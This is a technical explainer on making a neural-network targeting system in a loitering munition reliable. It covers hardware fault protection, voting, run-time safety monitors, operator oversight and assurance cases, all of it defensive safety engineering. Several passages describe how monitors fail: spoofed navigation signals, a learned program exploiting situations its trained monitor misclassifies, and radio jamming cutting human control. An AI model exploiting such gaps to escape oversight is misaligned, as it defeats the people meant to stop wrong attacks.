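This arithmetic doesn't apply to defective chips, because the fault stays with one munition. At Alibaba's rate, three or four of 10,000 munitions would have a processor that silently makes errors, compared with 0.05 soft errors in 10,000 flights. Alibaba's processors are used much more heavily and differ from those in a munition, and many defects would never affect a target score. A military that plans only for cosmic rays may still overlook the larger problem. An attacker with access to the hardware can also cause bit flips deliberately and choose damaging ones, so random failure rates don't apply to such attacks.

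Soft errors matter most in weapons that stay switched on for months, such as air-defence systems and automatic guns that guard a base. At 10,000 FIT each, 1,000 such guns would have about 88 soft errors a year. A flipped weight would remain in memory until somebody reloaded the network, much as the Patriot's timing error at Dhahran grew until somebody restarted the system. Regularly restarting the system and loading a correct copy of the weights would remove these errors but would not repair a defective chip.

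## How are hardware faults caught, and is that enough?

Restarting a gun's computer clears a flipped bit, but by then the bit may already have caused a wrong shot. Designers therefore add parts and checks that detect faults while the weapon is running. Some also repair the damage. These measures protect the network from broken or disturbed electronics, but not from mistakes it learned in training.

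### Protecting stored bits

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each group of data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular subset of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, some check bits no longer match, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit flipped. Six check bits are enough for 32 data bits, because they can form 64 patterns and only 38 bits could have flipped. A seventh check bit distinguishes two flips from one.

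Error-correcting memory corrects any single flipped bit in a group and reports any double flip. Three flips can look like a single one, so the memory may change the wrong bit. When Schmedding and colleagues damaged the weights of the driving system LBC, single flips in exponent bits, which error-correcting memory would have corrected, caused more hazards than double or triple flips.

Some chips correct data on its way to the processor but leave the wrong bit in memory, where a second flip can add to the error. Software can prevent this by regularly reading through memory and writing the corrected data back, which engineers call scrubbing. A single particle can also flip several neighbouring bits, so designers often put adjacent bits in different groups.

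*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out that error-correcting codes cover memory but not errors that arise inside the arithmetic circuits.

### Repeating the calculation

In a lockstep design, two identical processors run the same program on the same data, and a comparator checks that their outputs agree. The second processor often runs a clock cycle or two behind the first, so a brief power disturbance hits them at different points in the calculation. A mismatch doesn't show which processor is right, so the system has to repeat the calculation or stop. With triple redundancy, three copies run and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give, so the system can continue without a pause.

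A single processor can also run every computation twice and compare the results. This exposes most soft errors in the arithmetic, but a defective circuit may make the same mistake both times.

*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for satellites. The chip has 16 computing units that normally work on different parts of a picture. For a critical task, such as avoiding a collision, the units split into two halves that do the same work. If the halves disagree, the chip repeats only the last small piece of the calculation, which takes a few microseconds at most. In simulations with 100,000 faults each, the share of faults that led to a wrong result fell from about 7% to just over 0.2%. Nearly all the remaining failures came from faults in the voters and error-correcting circuits.

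### Checking a matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and there is a much cheaper check for that than doing it twice. Huang and Abraham published it in 1984. Take two small matrices and their product:

```
W = | 1  2 |     X = | 5  6 |     WX = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |          | 43  50 |
```

The processor adds up the columns of W, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies this row by X. The results are 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The columns of the product must have the same sums, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

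Suppose a flipped bit turns the 22 into 30. The second column then adds up to 80 instead of 72. The same method applied to the rows predicts sums of 41 and 93, but the first row now adds up to 49. The wrong entry must therefore be in the first row and second column, and it is 8 too high, so the processor can restore the 22.

The product of two 100 × 100 matrices takes a million multiplications, and each check adds only 10,000. The checks also have to read data from memory, and memory access already limits the speed of language models, as *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes.

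With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance and misses errors below it. *ReaLM* (2025) argues that a strict check flags many small errors that the network would mask anyway. If a weight was already wrong when the processor added up the columns, both sums contain the same mistake, so they agree and the check misses it. Developers can avoid this by calculating the column sums from the original weights and storing them with the network. The check also covers only matrix multiplication, which took about 67% of the processing time in one detection program that Tedeschi and colleagues mention, so the rest needs other protection.

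### Limits, self-tests and fresh copies

A method called Ranger records the highest and lowest values that a network's layers produce in fault-free runs, then replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit. In the earlier example, a flipped bit turned a product of 0.4 into about 1.4 × 10³⁸. If the highest value recorded for that layer was 6, Ranger would replace the faulty value with 6.

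Schmedding and colleagues tried this on four damaged versions of LBC. With a fault in layer 10 or 30, the car crashed in every run without the limits and in none with them. Even with the limits, it crashed in every run with a fault in layer 37 and in 78% of runs with a fault in layer 38, both near the network's output. In the munition, a limit on the final score could be useless. If real targets sometimes score 9, the software will reduce an enormous false score only to 9, which is still above the threshold of 5. It would be safer to treat any score outside the normal range as a fault and hold fire.

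Self-tests check for permanent damage by running calculations with known answers. Tests run at long intervals are too slow to catch soft errors, and they can miss a defect that affects only a few numbers, like the one in the processor that miscalculated 1.1⁵³.

To check the weights, the software computes a 32-bit code from all of them and compares it with a stored value. If the two differ, the software loads a fresh copy of the weights from flash memory. Random damage has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing a matching code. A network with three million 8-bit weights takes up three megabytes, so the munition could run this check in a fraction of a second before every attack.

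Radiation-hardened chips use special materials or circuits that make bits harder to flip. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, defence and aerospace companies buy too few chips to justify special manufacturing processes for the most advanced designs. A hardened processor is therefore usually slower and more expensive than a commercial one of the same age.

These are typical costs, relative to the part that each method protects:

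| Protection | Extra area | Extra energy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | 22% more bits | small | small |
| Lockstep | just over 100% | about 100% | a few clock cycles |
| Safe-NEureka's split array | 15% | 88–123% | 70–90% |
| Triple redundancy | over 200% | about 200% | a few clock cycles |
| Matrix checksums (100 × 100) | none, in software | small | 1–2% more multiplications |
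| Limits on values | none, in software | negligible | negligible |
| Reloading weights | room for a second copy | small | a fraction of a second |

### What the strictest car standard requires

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Its strictest level, ASIL D, applies to parts such as airbags and anti-lock brakes, and it sets three targets for hardware. According to the chipmaker Renesas, the design must detect and control more than 99% of single-point faults, which could cause an accident on their own, and deal with more than 90% of latent faults, which do harm only in combination with another fault. A lockstep comparator that always reports "equal" has a latent fault, because nobody notices it until one of the processors fails. The third target is a rate of dangerous hardware failures below 10 FIT.

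The munition's failure budget allows its hardware 200,000 FIT, 20,000 times the 10 FIT allowed for cars, mostly because cars run for far more hours in total. If 100 million cars each drive for an hour a day, 10 FIT means one dangerous failure a day, while the munitions fly only 5,000 hours in total. All three targets cover only faults in the electronics, so they don't include errors a detector makes on healthy hardware, such as mistaking a harvester for a tank.

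*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial chip design against the 10 FIT limit. The Ethos-U55 is a small neural-network processor for devices such as security cameras and comes in four sizes. The researchers injected single-bit faults into a simulation of its circuits and counted the wrong answers. In Pickard (2024), *When zero becomes one*, the lead author speaks of six to seven billion bit flips, but the paper reports over two million injected faults for each of three networks. It uses the statistical method Thales to estimate the effect of hundreds of billions of possible faults.

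The Ethos would be one part of a car's main chip, so the researchers gave it a share of the 10 FIT in proportion to its area, from 12% for the smallest size to 27% for the largest. This allows one wrong answer in roughly 4 to 10 quadrillion runs of a network. (The paper prints the shares as 0.12 to 0.27 FIT, but its limits per run match 1.2 to 2.7 FIT.) All four sizes missed their limit, though the researchers say they met the looser 100 FIT limit of levels B and C. The shares look large for such a small processor, and smaller shares would make the limits even stricter.

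The size of a circuit block was a poor guide to how much harm its faults did. The most vulnerable blocks were the one that controls the order of the calculations and the one that decodes the weights. In the smallest Ethos, duplicating these two and using hardened circuits in the other four was enough to meet the limit. The largest needed duplicates of five of its six blocks. The abstract gives the extra area as 38% and the results section gives it as 53%, both much less than the 100% for duplicating everything. These figures are calculated and assume that duplication catches every error in a block and that the memory has its own protection.

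In theory, even an unprotected Ethos would be good enough for the munition. If soft errors caused one wrong answer in 10¹⁵ runs, ten times the limit for the smallest size, that rate would still be five billion times lower than the munition's allowed rate of one error per 200,000 non-targets.

### Commercial chips in a proton beam

The closest public evidence for weapons in harsher conditions comes from space research. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) exposed one of Google's data-centre chips to protons. They estimate that if the chip ran once per second in low orbit, it would make a silent error about once in three million runs. That is one-fifteenth of the rate at which the munition is allowed to misjudge non-targets, and not every error would change a classification. The chip survived 20 times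 the radiation dose it would receive in five years, although its memory began to show irregularities at less than three times the five-year dose.

Other results are less reassuring. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) cites earlier work that found two popular commercial accelerators, Intel's Myriad X and Google's Edge TPU, suitable only for short missions in low orbit. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested an unprotected accelerator on a commercial chip, using main memory without error correction. The network repeatedly classified ten small pictures, in blocks of 100 answers. In one block, it gave 61 correct answers and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the pictures showed a bird.

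The program kept running at its usual pace, the system log showed no related error, a memory test had passed just before, and the power readings were in their usual range. A watchdog, a timer that restarts a program when it stops responding, would not have restarted it. The wrong answers went on for about 0.9 seconds, until the scheduled end of the block, when the system reloaded the model and the accelerator's settings. It is unclear whether the reload cured the fault, because the next block never finished. In 0.9 seconds, a munition diving at 50 metres per second would have covered 45 metres. If the repeated answer had been "armoured vehicle", the munition could have attacked anything in view.

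The test produced only two such episodes of wrong answers, along with seven interruptions that needed at least a restart. All nine began under a wide beam that also hit the separate memory chip. But the researchers used the wide beam later in the campaign, when the board had already absorbed more radiation, so they could not tell whether the memory was the cause.

Few researchers test protection under radiation. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviewed 47 papers on accelerators built from reprogrammable chips. Only 15 discussed radiation, and only one research group had combined triple redundancy with scrubbing, tested the design in a radiation beam and reported its failure rate.

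### How much a vote is worth

Suppose the munition carries three processors, each with a 0.000005 chance of a soft error in one flight, and every such error makes the answer wrong. The vote fails if at least two processors are wrong. With *p* as the chance for one processor, the chance of this is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3 × 0.000005² = 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹

or about one flight in 13 billion. The calculation assumes a perfect voter and independent faults. If the voter is so simple that it fails only a hundredth as often as a processor, it will still fail in 5 × 10⁻⁸ of flights, almost 700 times as often as two processors fail together. The processors may also share a power supply or a clock. If one fault in 1,000 comes from such a shared part and disturbs all three, that adds 5 × 10⁻⁹, or 67 times the calculated figure. Any extra money should therefore go into the voter and the shared parts, because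 a fourth processor would hardly reduce the total.

The vote also doesn't catch learned mistakes, because all three processors run the same network. If such mistakes cause nine false engagements in 10,000 flights, there will still be nine with triple redundancy.

### Would three different networks help?

Developers could train three different networks and combine their outputs by vote. Engineers once hoped this approach would work for ordinary programs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the experiment with 27 versions of one program that Butler and Finelli describe. Students at two American universities had each written a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In a million tests, 23 of the 27 versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times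 as many as one would expect if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers working separately had made mistakes in handling the same ones.

Voting still helped. Averaged over all 2,925 possible groups of three programs, a majority vote failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures by a factor of several hundred.

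Recent studies have also found strong correlations between the errors of different language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated numerical quantities, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula for grouped observations that applied to video frames, 30 such answers are worth 1.65 independent ones, and three are worth about 1.4.

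A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right and the majority vote only 84.3%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

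Language models learn from much the same text, so these figures do not apply directly to target recognition. Detectors trained on separately collected pictures, or using different sensors, may share fewer errors. Suppose that three networks each misjudge five non-targets in a million. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would misjudge 75 in a trillion, by the same arithmetic as for the processors. If one in ten of each network's errors is on objects that all three misjudge, such as harvesters, the vote will misjudge at least one non-target in two million. That is a worthwhile improvement, at best tenfold, but to demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, testers would need to run the system on about six million varied non-targets without an error.

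### Cheap munitions

A cheap munition uses commercial chips, and its makers have to justify any added weight, power use or cost. Weight and power don't always rule out a second processor running in lockstep with the first. If the motor uses 200 watts and each processor uses 5 (invented figures), the second processor would shorten a 30-minute flight by about 43 seconds. In a larger missile with a powerful processor and little cooling, the heat could matter more.

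The price of a second processor is harder to justify. At an assumed $50 each, second processors for 10,000 munitions would cost $500,000. At a soft-error rate of 10,000 FIT, they would prevent at most 0.05 false engagements over all the planned flights. Spending the same money on pictures of farm vehicles or on test flights would probably save more lives, because it could reduce the nine false engagements that the error budget allows for software and learned mistakes.

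Defective chips are a better reason than radiation to add a second processor. At Alibaba's rate, three or four of 10,000 munitions would contain a defective chip, and if each attacked the wrong target, they would exceed the hardware's allowance of one false engagement. Factory tests can find many of these chips and cost much less than a second processor, so a maker who saves money on testing takes a greater risk than one who leaves out radiation protection.

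Some checks take almost no time. The munition can verify its weights before an attack and hold fire if the score is out of range. It can also run the network again on the next picture, which would expose a brief error in the arithmetic. Repetition would not have exposed the fault that made the network report a bird 39 times in a row, because the wrong answer stayed the same. To catch that kind of fault, the munition could store a picture of an empty field and run the network on it just before the dive. If the network reports an armoured vehicle there, the munition should break off. The test takes a hundredth of a second, about the time the munition needs to dive half a metre.

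## Can a verified monitor make an unverified model safe?

Checking the munition's network against a picture of an empty field is a simple test that can stop an attack even though nobody has verified the network. Engineers call the general form of this idea run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned controller that proposes an action, such as a steering command, and a run-time monitor, simple enough to verify, that calculates whether the vehicle could still recover after that action. If it could, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, a verified backup controller takes over.

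The monitor works the same way whatever produced the command. Developers can therefore retrain the network without verifying the monitor again, but they have to restart the count of test flights.

The monitor may enforce a rule as simple as "stay above 100 metres", but a vehicle can obey the rule now and be certain to break it a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor therefore needs a safe set, which contains only the situations from which the backup can keep to the rule indefinitely.

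Let *x* stand for the vehicle's position, speed and direction, and let *c*(*x*) be the margin by which it obeys the rule. If the backup takes over at *x*, the vehicle will be at *x*ᵦ(*t*) after *t* seconds. The smallest margin during the recovery is

*h*(*x*) = min *c*(*x*ᵦ(*t*)) over all *t* ≥ 0

and the backup takes over as soon as *h*(*x*) ≤ ε, where ε is a small reserve.

### A minimum altitude

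Suppose the munition must stay above an altitude *H*ₘᵢₙ while it searches. It is at altitude *H* and descending at speed *V* and an angle γ below the horizontal. Nothing happens for a reaction time τ, while the computer finishes its check and the fins move. The munition then pulls up along a circular arc of radius *V*²/*a*, where *a* is the upward acceleration left after subtracting gravity (treated as constant, for simplicity). The backup must take over when

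*H* − *V*τ sin γ − (*V*²/*a*)(1 − cos γ) ≤ *H*ₘᵢₙ + ε

A munition diving at 50 metres per second and an angle of 60 degrees, with a reaction time of half a second and a pull-up acceleration of 20 m/s², loses 22 metres of height before it reacts and 62 metres in the pull-up. With a floor of 100 metres and a reserve of 10 metres, the backup has to take over at about 194 metres. At twice the speed, this rises to about 403 metres, because the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed.

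The guarantee depends on these numbers being accurate. If the reaction actually takes a full second, the munition loses another 22 metres and ends up 12 metres below the floor, even if the monitor's code is correct. Engineers can use a larger reserve, but then the backup will interrupt flights that were never in danger.

### Too early or too late

The US Air Force faced this choice with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises human pilots. In May 2016 a student in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

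To decide when the system should act, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Preventing collisions was the system's third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would make pilots switch the system off.

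ASTM F3269 is the main standard for this kind of design. The American standards body ASTM published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it to aircraft systems generally in 2021. It separates the unassured "complex function" from a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and a part that checks incoming data. Developers concentrate their verification on everything around the complex function. The standard describes an architecture but leaves the choice of limits to the developers, so a reviewer still has to check whether they have considered every hazard.

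If the munition's network steers it toward leaving the permitted area on one flight in 100, and the monitor fails to stop it one time in 10,000, the munition will leave the area on one flight in a million, provided that the two failures are independent. But if both rely on the same satellite receiver and an enemy transmits false signals, the monitor may calculate that the munition is well inside the area while it is flying out. A faulty navigation system could similarly cause Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers made it stay inactive when a system it depends on has failed.

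### The X-62A

The best-known flights of learned controllers under such protection were on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Its safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school left the safety system unchanged when it installed the learned controllers.

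The controllers had learned dogfighting in simulation, where they beat human pilots but were not bound by rules against overloading the aircraft. The developers added such rules before the real flights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights.

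The safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The number of automatic safety trips would be better evidence about the controllers, but the Air Force does not appear to have published it. Even if no pilot had to take over in any of the 21 flights, the zero-failure formula would rule out only takeover rates above 13%, or about one flight in eight. The teams also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between flights, so the flights weren't repeated trials of one system.

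The safety system's clearest benefit was faster testing. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the team could fly a controller, update it and fly it again within hours. That is a good reason to use run-time assurance on a test range, but a munition in its final dive lacks the trained pilot and several kilometres of altitude that form part of the X-62A's backup.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report on a gentler design that they flew on the same aircraft in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly, it mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

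command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−β*h*)

Here β is a constant that sets how early the mixing begins. Far inside the safe set, *h* is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge, λ is 1 and the backup, a level 180-degree turn, has full control. In 14 tests over five flights, pilots tried to break through altitude limits and a geofence, a boundary on the map. The aircraft stayed within both, but it exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g because the real control surfaces behaved less simply than those in the model.

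Some tests also led to rapid losses of speed. The system had no rule to prevent these, and a monitor enforces only the limits written into it.

In all of these tests, the monitor supervised a human pilot. The design should work for a learned controller too, and *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system that steered a simulated X-62A, flown by a neural network, away from another aircraft. A well-behaved network may rarely give its monitor reason to intervene, so the plan for a hypothetical flight test in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) adds flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network.

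The early X-62A flights used no real targeting sensors (*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), but in eight flights in April 2026, a learned controller used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company, which built the controller and the sensor, calls the intercepts successful but doesn't give the number of failed attempts or safety interventions. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel programme tested stricter rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, but it gives no results either. Another Air Force programme, VENOM, plans similar tests on F-16s in their operational configuration.

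### Limits for the munition

The loitering munition can carry several monitors of this kind, and engineers can verify all of them as ordinary software or hardware:

| Limit | Hazard it bounds | Hazard it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | Attacks outside the area | Wrong targets inside it |
| Time limit | Attacks long after the commander's decision | Civilians who arrive in the meantime |
| Arming interlock | Explosions near the crew or on the way | Explosions at the wrong target |
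| Abort | Attacks that continue after an alarm | Errors that raise no alarm |
| Self-destruction | Live warheads left on the ground | Harm to people near the explosion |

Each limit needs its own switching condition. For an abort, the floor is the ground. With the figures above and the same 10-metre reserve, the munition must begin its recovery no lower than 94 metres, about 2.2 seconds before impact. An alarm after that point comes too late for a pull-up, although the fuze could still disarm the warhead.

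The end of the flight is harder because the munition cannot keep circling until a pilot takes over, as an aircraft under backup control can. Suppose it flies at 30 metres per second and can safely destroy itself in an empty field six kilometres away. It needs 200 seconds to get there, or 300 against a headwind of 10 metres per second. If it has power for 30 minutes, it must stop searching after 25 to allow for the headwind. If the monitor only checked whether 30 minutes had passed, the munition would run out of power and come down wherever it happened to be.

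The monitor also needs a rule for when the network may attack again after an abort. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the danger is over, from latched ones, which wait for a separate condition. An unlatched munition could break off its attack on a bus, climb back into the safe set and dive at the same bus again. A latched one could wait for an operator or give up the attack for the rest of the flight.

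The area limit helps with target recognition more than the table suggests. If a commander draws the boundary so that only 20 of the 200 non-targets lie inside, and the network's errors are evenly spread, false engagements fall from ten per 10,000 flights to one. The monitor can also keep the munition away from farmland during the harvest, but it cannot protect a farmer who drives his harvester along a road inside the area.

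### Checking the target

Object recognition lacks a specification, so *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) proposes specifying what the whole system must do, without reference to the learned component. A self-driving car, for instance, must keep a minimum distance from every object. A monitor with a laser scanner can check this without classifying the object as a pedestrian or a lamp post.

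A distance rule works for a car because a car should not hit anything, but it is useless for a munition, which is supposed to hit its target. The corresponding rule for the munition is "hit only armoured vehicles", and a monitor for that rule would face the original problem of recognising them. If the monitor used a second network, engineers would have to verify that network, and it might share the first one's mistakes, as seen with voting among different networks.

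Training the monitor on human decisions doesn't avoid this. William Saunders and colleagues developed a method, described by Xiang and colleagues, in which a person watches a learning program and blocks dangerous actions until a second program, trained on those decisions, can take over. In tests on video games, the method prevented every catastrophe when catastrophes were easy to recognise, but only some when they were more complex, partly because the game-playing program found situations that the second program misclassified.

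Simple measurements can catch some errors. The munition can estimate an object's length from its apparent size and its distance, measured with a laser rangefinder. The hull of a T-72 tank is about 7 metres long and many city buses are about 12, so the monitor could reject most buses. Such a rule is worth having, and engineers can verify it and measure its accuracy. But many harvesters and trucks are close to a tank in size, so the rule would not reject them.

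### Detecting the unfamiliar

A monitor could instead check whether the network is operating in the conditions its developers prepared it for. The date and region are easy to check with a clock and a satellite receiver. Detecting fog or smoke may require a camera and another learned component, and the National Academies warn that this component's errors then become the monitor's errors.

Unfamiliar objects are the hardest case. A novelty detector gives each object an unfamiliarity score, and the designers choose a limit above which the munition holds fire. The 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, compared many such detectors on networks trained on everyday photographs. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the better detectors scored the unfamiliar one higher about 95% of the time when it was very different from the training data, but a little under 80% of the time when it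 was similar.

Those results are three years old, and militaries do not appear to have published comparable ones for target recognition. They still illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width, and that the designers accept losing 5% of real targets to false alarms:

| Unfamiliar picture scores higher | Unfamiliar objects caught | Unfamiliar objects missed |
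|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 75% | 25% |
| 78% of the time | 29% | 71% |

A harvester that the network mistakes for a tank probably belongs in the second row. To catch 95% of such objects, the munition would have to hold fire on about 71% of real targets.

The munition can hold fire without abandoning the attack. The National Academies suggest that a car that cannot identify a distant object should slow down and approach until it can. Similarly, the munition could circle once more and look from another side, which would use a minute of battery. This helps if the first view was poor, but the network may misidentify a harvester from every side.

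### A person as the monitor

An operator who must approve each attack is also a monitor, and may recognise a harvester at once, but needs time to act. A munition that begins its dive at 400 metres reaches the ground in about 9.2 seconds. An abort in the last 2.2 seconds is too late, and delays in the video and the return signal might take another second, which leaves six seconds to notice a mistake. An operator with six munitions diving together would have about one second for each. Approval before the dive allows more time, but the target is then further away and harder to recognise.

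People also tend to accept what a machine proposes, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. The aid failed to point out some events. Students who had it responded to only 59% of those events, while students without it responded correctly to 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

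Students may be less careful than soldiers, but professional pilots did no better. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, every pilot who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down. Some knowledge of AI may not help either. In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with and without advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow AI advice, and those with a little more experience relied on it too much.

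With the threshold set for one false engagement per 1,000 flights, the munition would propose about 9,430 correct attacks and ten wrong ones in 10,000 flights. An operator who approved 20 attacks a day would see a wrong one about every 47 days. Operators would stop only three or four of the ten if they followed wrong proposals as often as Skitka's students did, but nearly all of them at 97% accuracy. The true figure could lie anywhere in between, so a military that relies on its operators needs to measure it. Trainers can do this by mixing pictures of harvesters and buses into exercises without warning. They can also hide the network's score until the operator has judged the picture, to make the judgement more independent.

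### When the link fails

A human monitor depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. The munition can easily detect the loss, for example by checking for a signal from the operator every half second, but its designers must decide what it does next. If it holds fire, a jammer protects every tank nearby. If it attacks on its own, the rate of false engagements returns to that of the neural network alone. A military that relied on the operator's corrections to stay within its failure budget would then exceed it.

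A compromise is to let the munition finish an attack only on an object that the operator approved before the link failed. The network then doesn't choose the target, but the tracker still has to follow it. If the approved tank passes behind a building and a bus comes out on the other side, the tracker may follow the bus, and the operator can no longer stop the attack. Some drones avoid radio jamming by trailing an optical fibre, which keeps the operator in contact until it breaks or runs out.

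## How do militaries certify such weapons now?

Tests, proofs, protected electronics and monitors each deal with some of the ways the loitering munition can fail. Before troops receive it, officials have to decide whether the combined evidence is sufficient. Britain has long required developers to present such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Staff of the Pentagon's AI office proposed a similar approach in 2025.

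### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case begins with a claim about the whole system. For the munition, it might be "Over open desert in daylight, the munition makes at most one false engagement per 1,000 flights." The developers split this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. They also write an argument for why the top claim must be true if the smaller ones are.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
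|---|---|---|
| The written software attacks only at scores above 5, inside the area and within 30 minutes | Traces, MC/DC tests, code review | The requirement may contain the wrong threshold |
| The network causes at most nine false engagements in 10,000 flights | 3,328 test flights without one | The range may have had no harvesters |
| Hardware faults cause at most one in 10,000 flights | Beam tests, a check of the weights before each attack | Some chips may have manufacturing defects |
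| The monitor keeps the munition inside the desert | Verified code, flight tests | An enemy may send false satellite signals |
| Every munition carries the tested network | A check code compared at loading | Someone may install a retrained network with a new code |

The network is allowed only nine tenths of the limit, so its zero-failure test takes 3,328 flights instead of 2,995. The argument then adds nine and one to get ten false engagements per 10,000 flights. That sum is right only if the table covers every cause. The table omits operators entering the wrong coordinates, so a careful reviewer would reject the argument even if every row were true.

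Engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute distinguished three kinds. The first shows that the claim is false, as a video of the munition diving at a harvester would. The second discredits the evidence, for example by showing that testers logged a dive at a bus as a hit on a tank. The third shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if the test range had no farms, even 3,328 perfect flights would not support a claim about farmland.

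Developers can answer a defeater with more evidence or with a narrower claim. Adding "over open desert" to the claim answers the defeater about harvesters without any extra flights, but the commander can then no longer use the munition over farmland.

Small doubts also accumulate. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer can be only 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵). To be 95% sure of all five, the reviewer would need to be about 99% sure of each.

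An assurance case gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, but the people who write it usually want the weapon to pass. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 versions of one program, warned in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and she wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe instead.

In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, finished about two years earlier, had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The safety case contained many defeaters, or reasons to doubt its own conclusion, but nobody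 followed them up.

### Building the case for a learned component

The best-known method for the learned part of such a case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a template for the argument. Applied to the munition, they look like this:

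1. Engineers state what the network does in the weapon and which hazards it can cause.
2. They turn the limit for the weapon into requirements for the network, such as "at most 4.5 non-targets per million score above 5", and state the distances, angles and weather in which these apply.
3. They write requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collect separate sets for training, for testing during development and for the final verification.
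4. They train the network and record why they chose its design.
5. People who did not train it verify it with data that the developers have never seen.
6. Engineers install it in the weapon, test the whole system and keep a log of its errors.

In the second stage, someone has to set a numerical requirement for the network before anyone collects images. The third stage is the natural place to discover the missing harvesters, because the data must be complete for the stated operating domain, and a reviewer can ask for a list of everything that stands or moves there. AMLAS supplies neither that list nor an acceptable error rate, so two teams can both follow it faithfully and produce very different networks.

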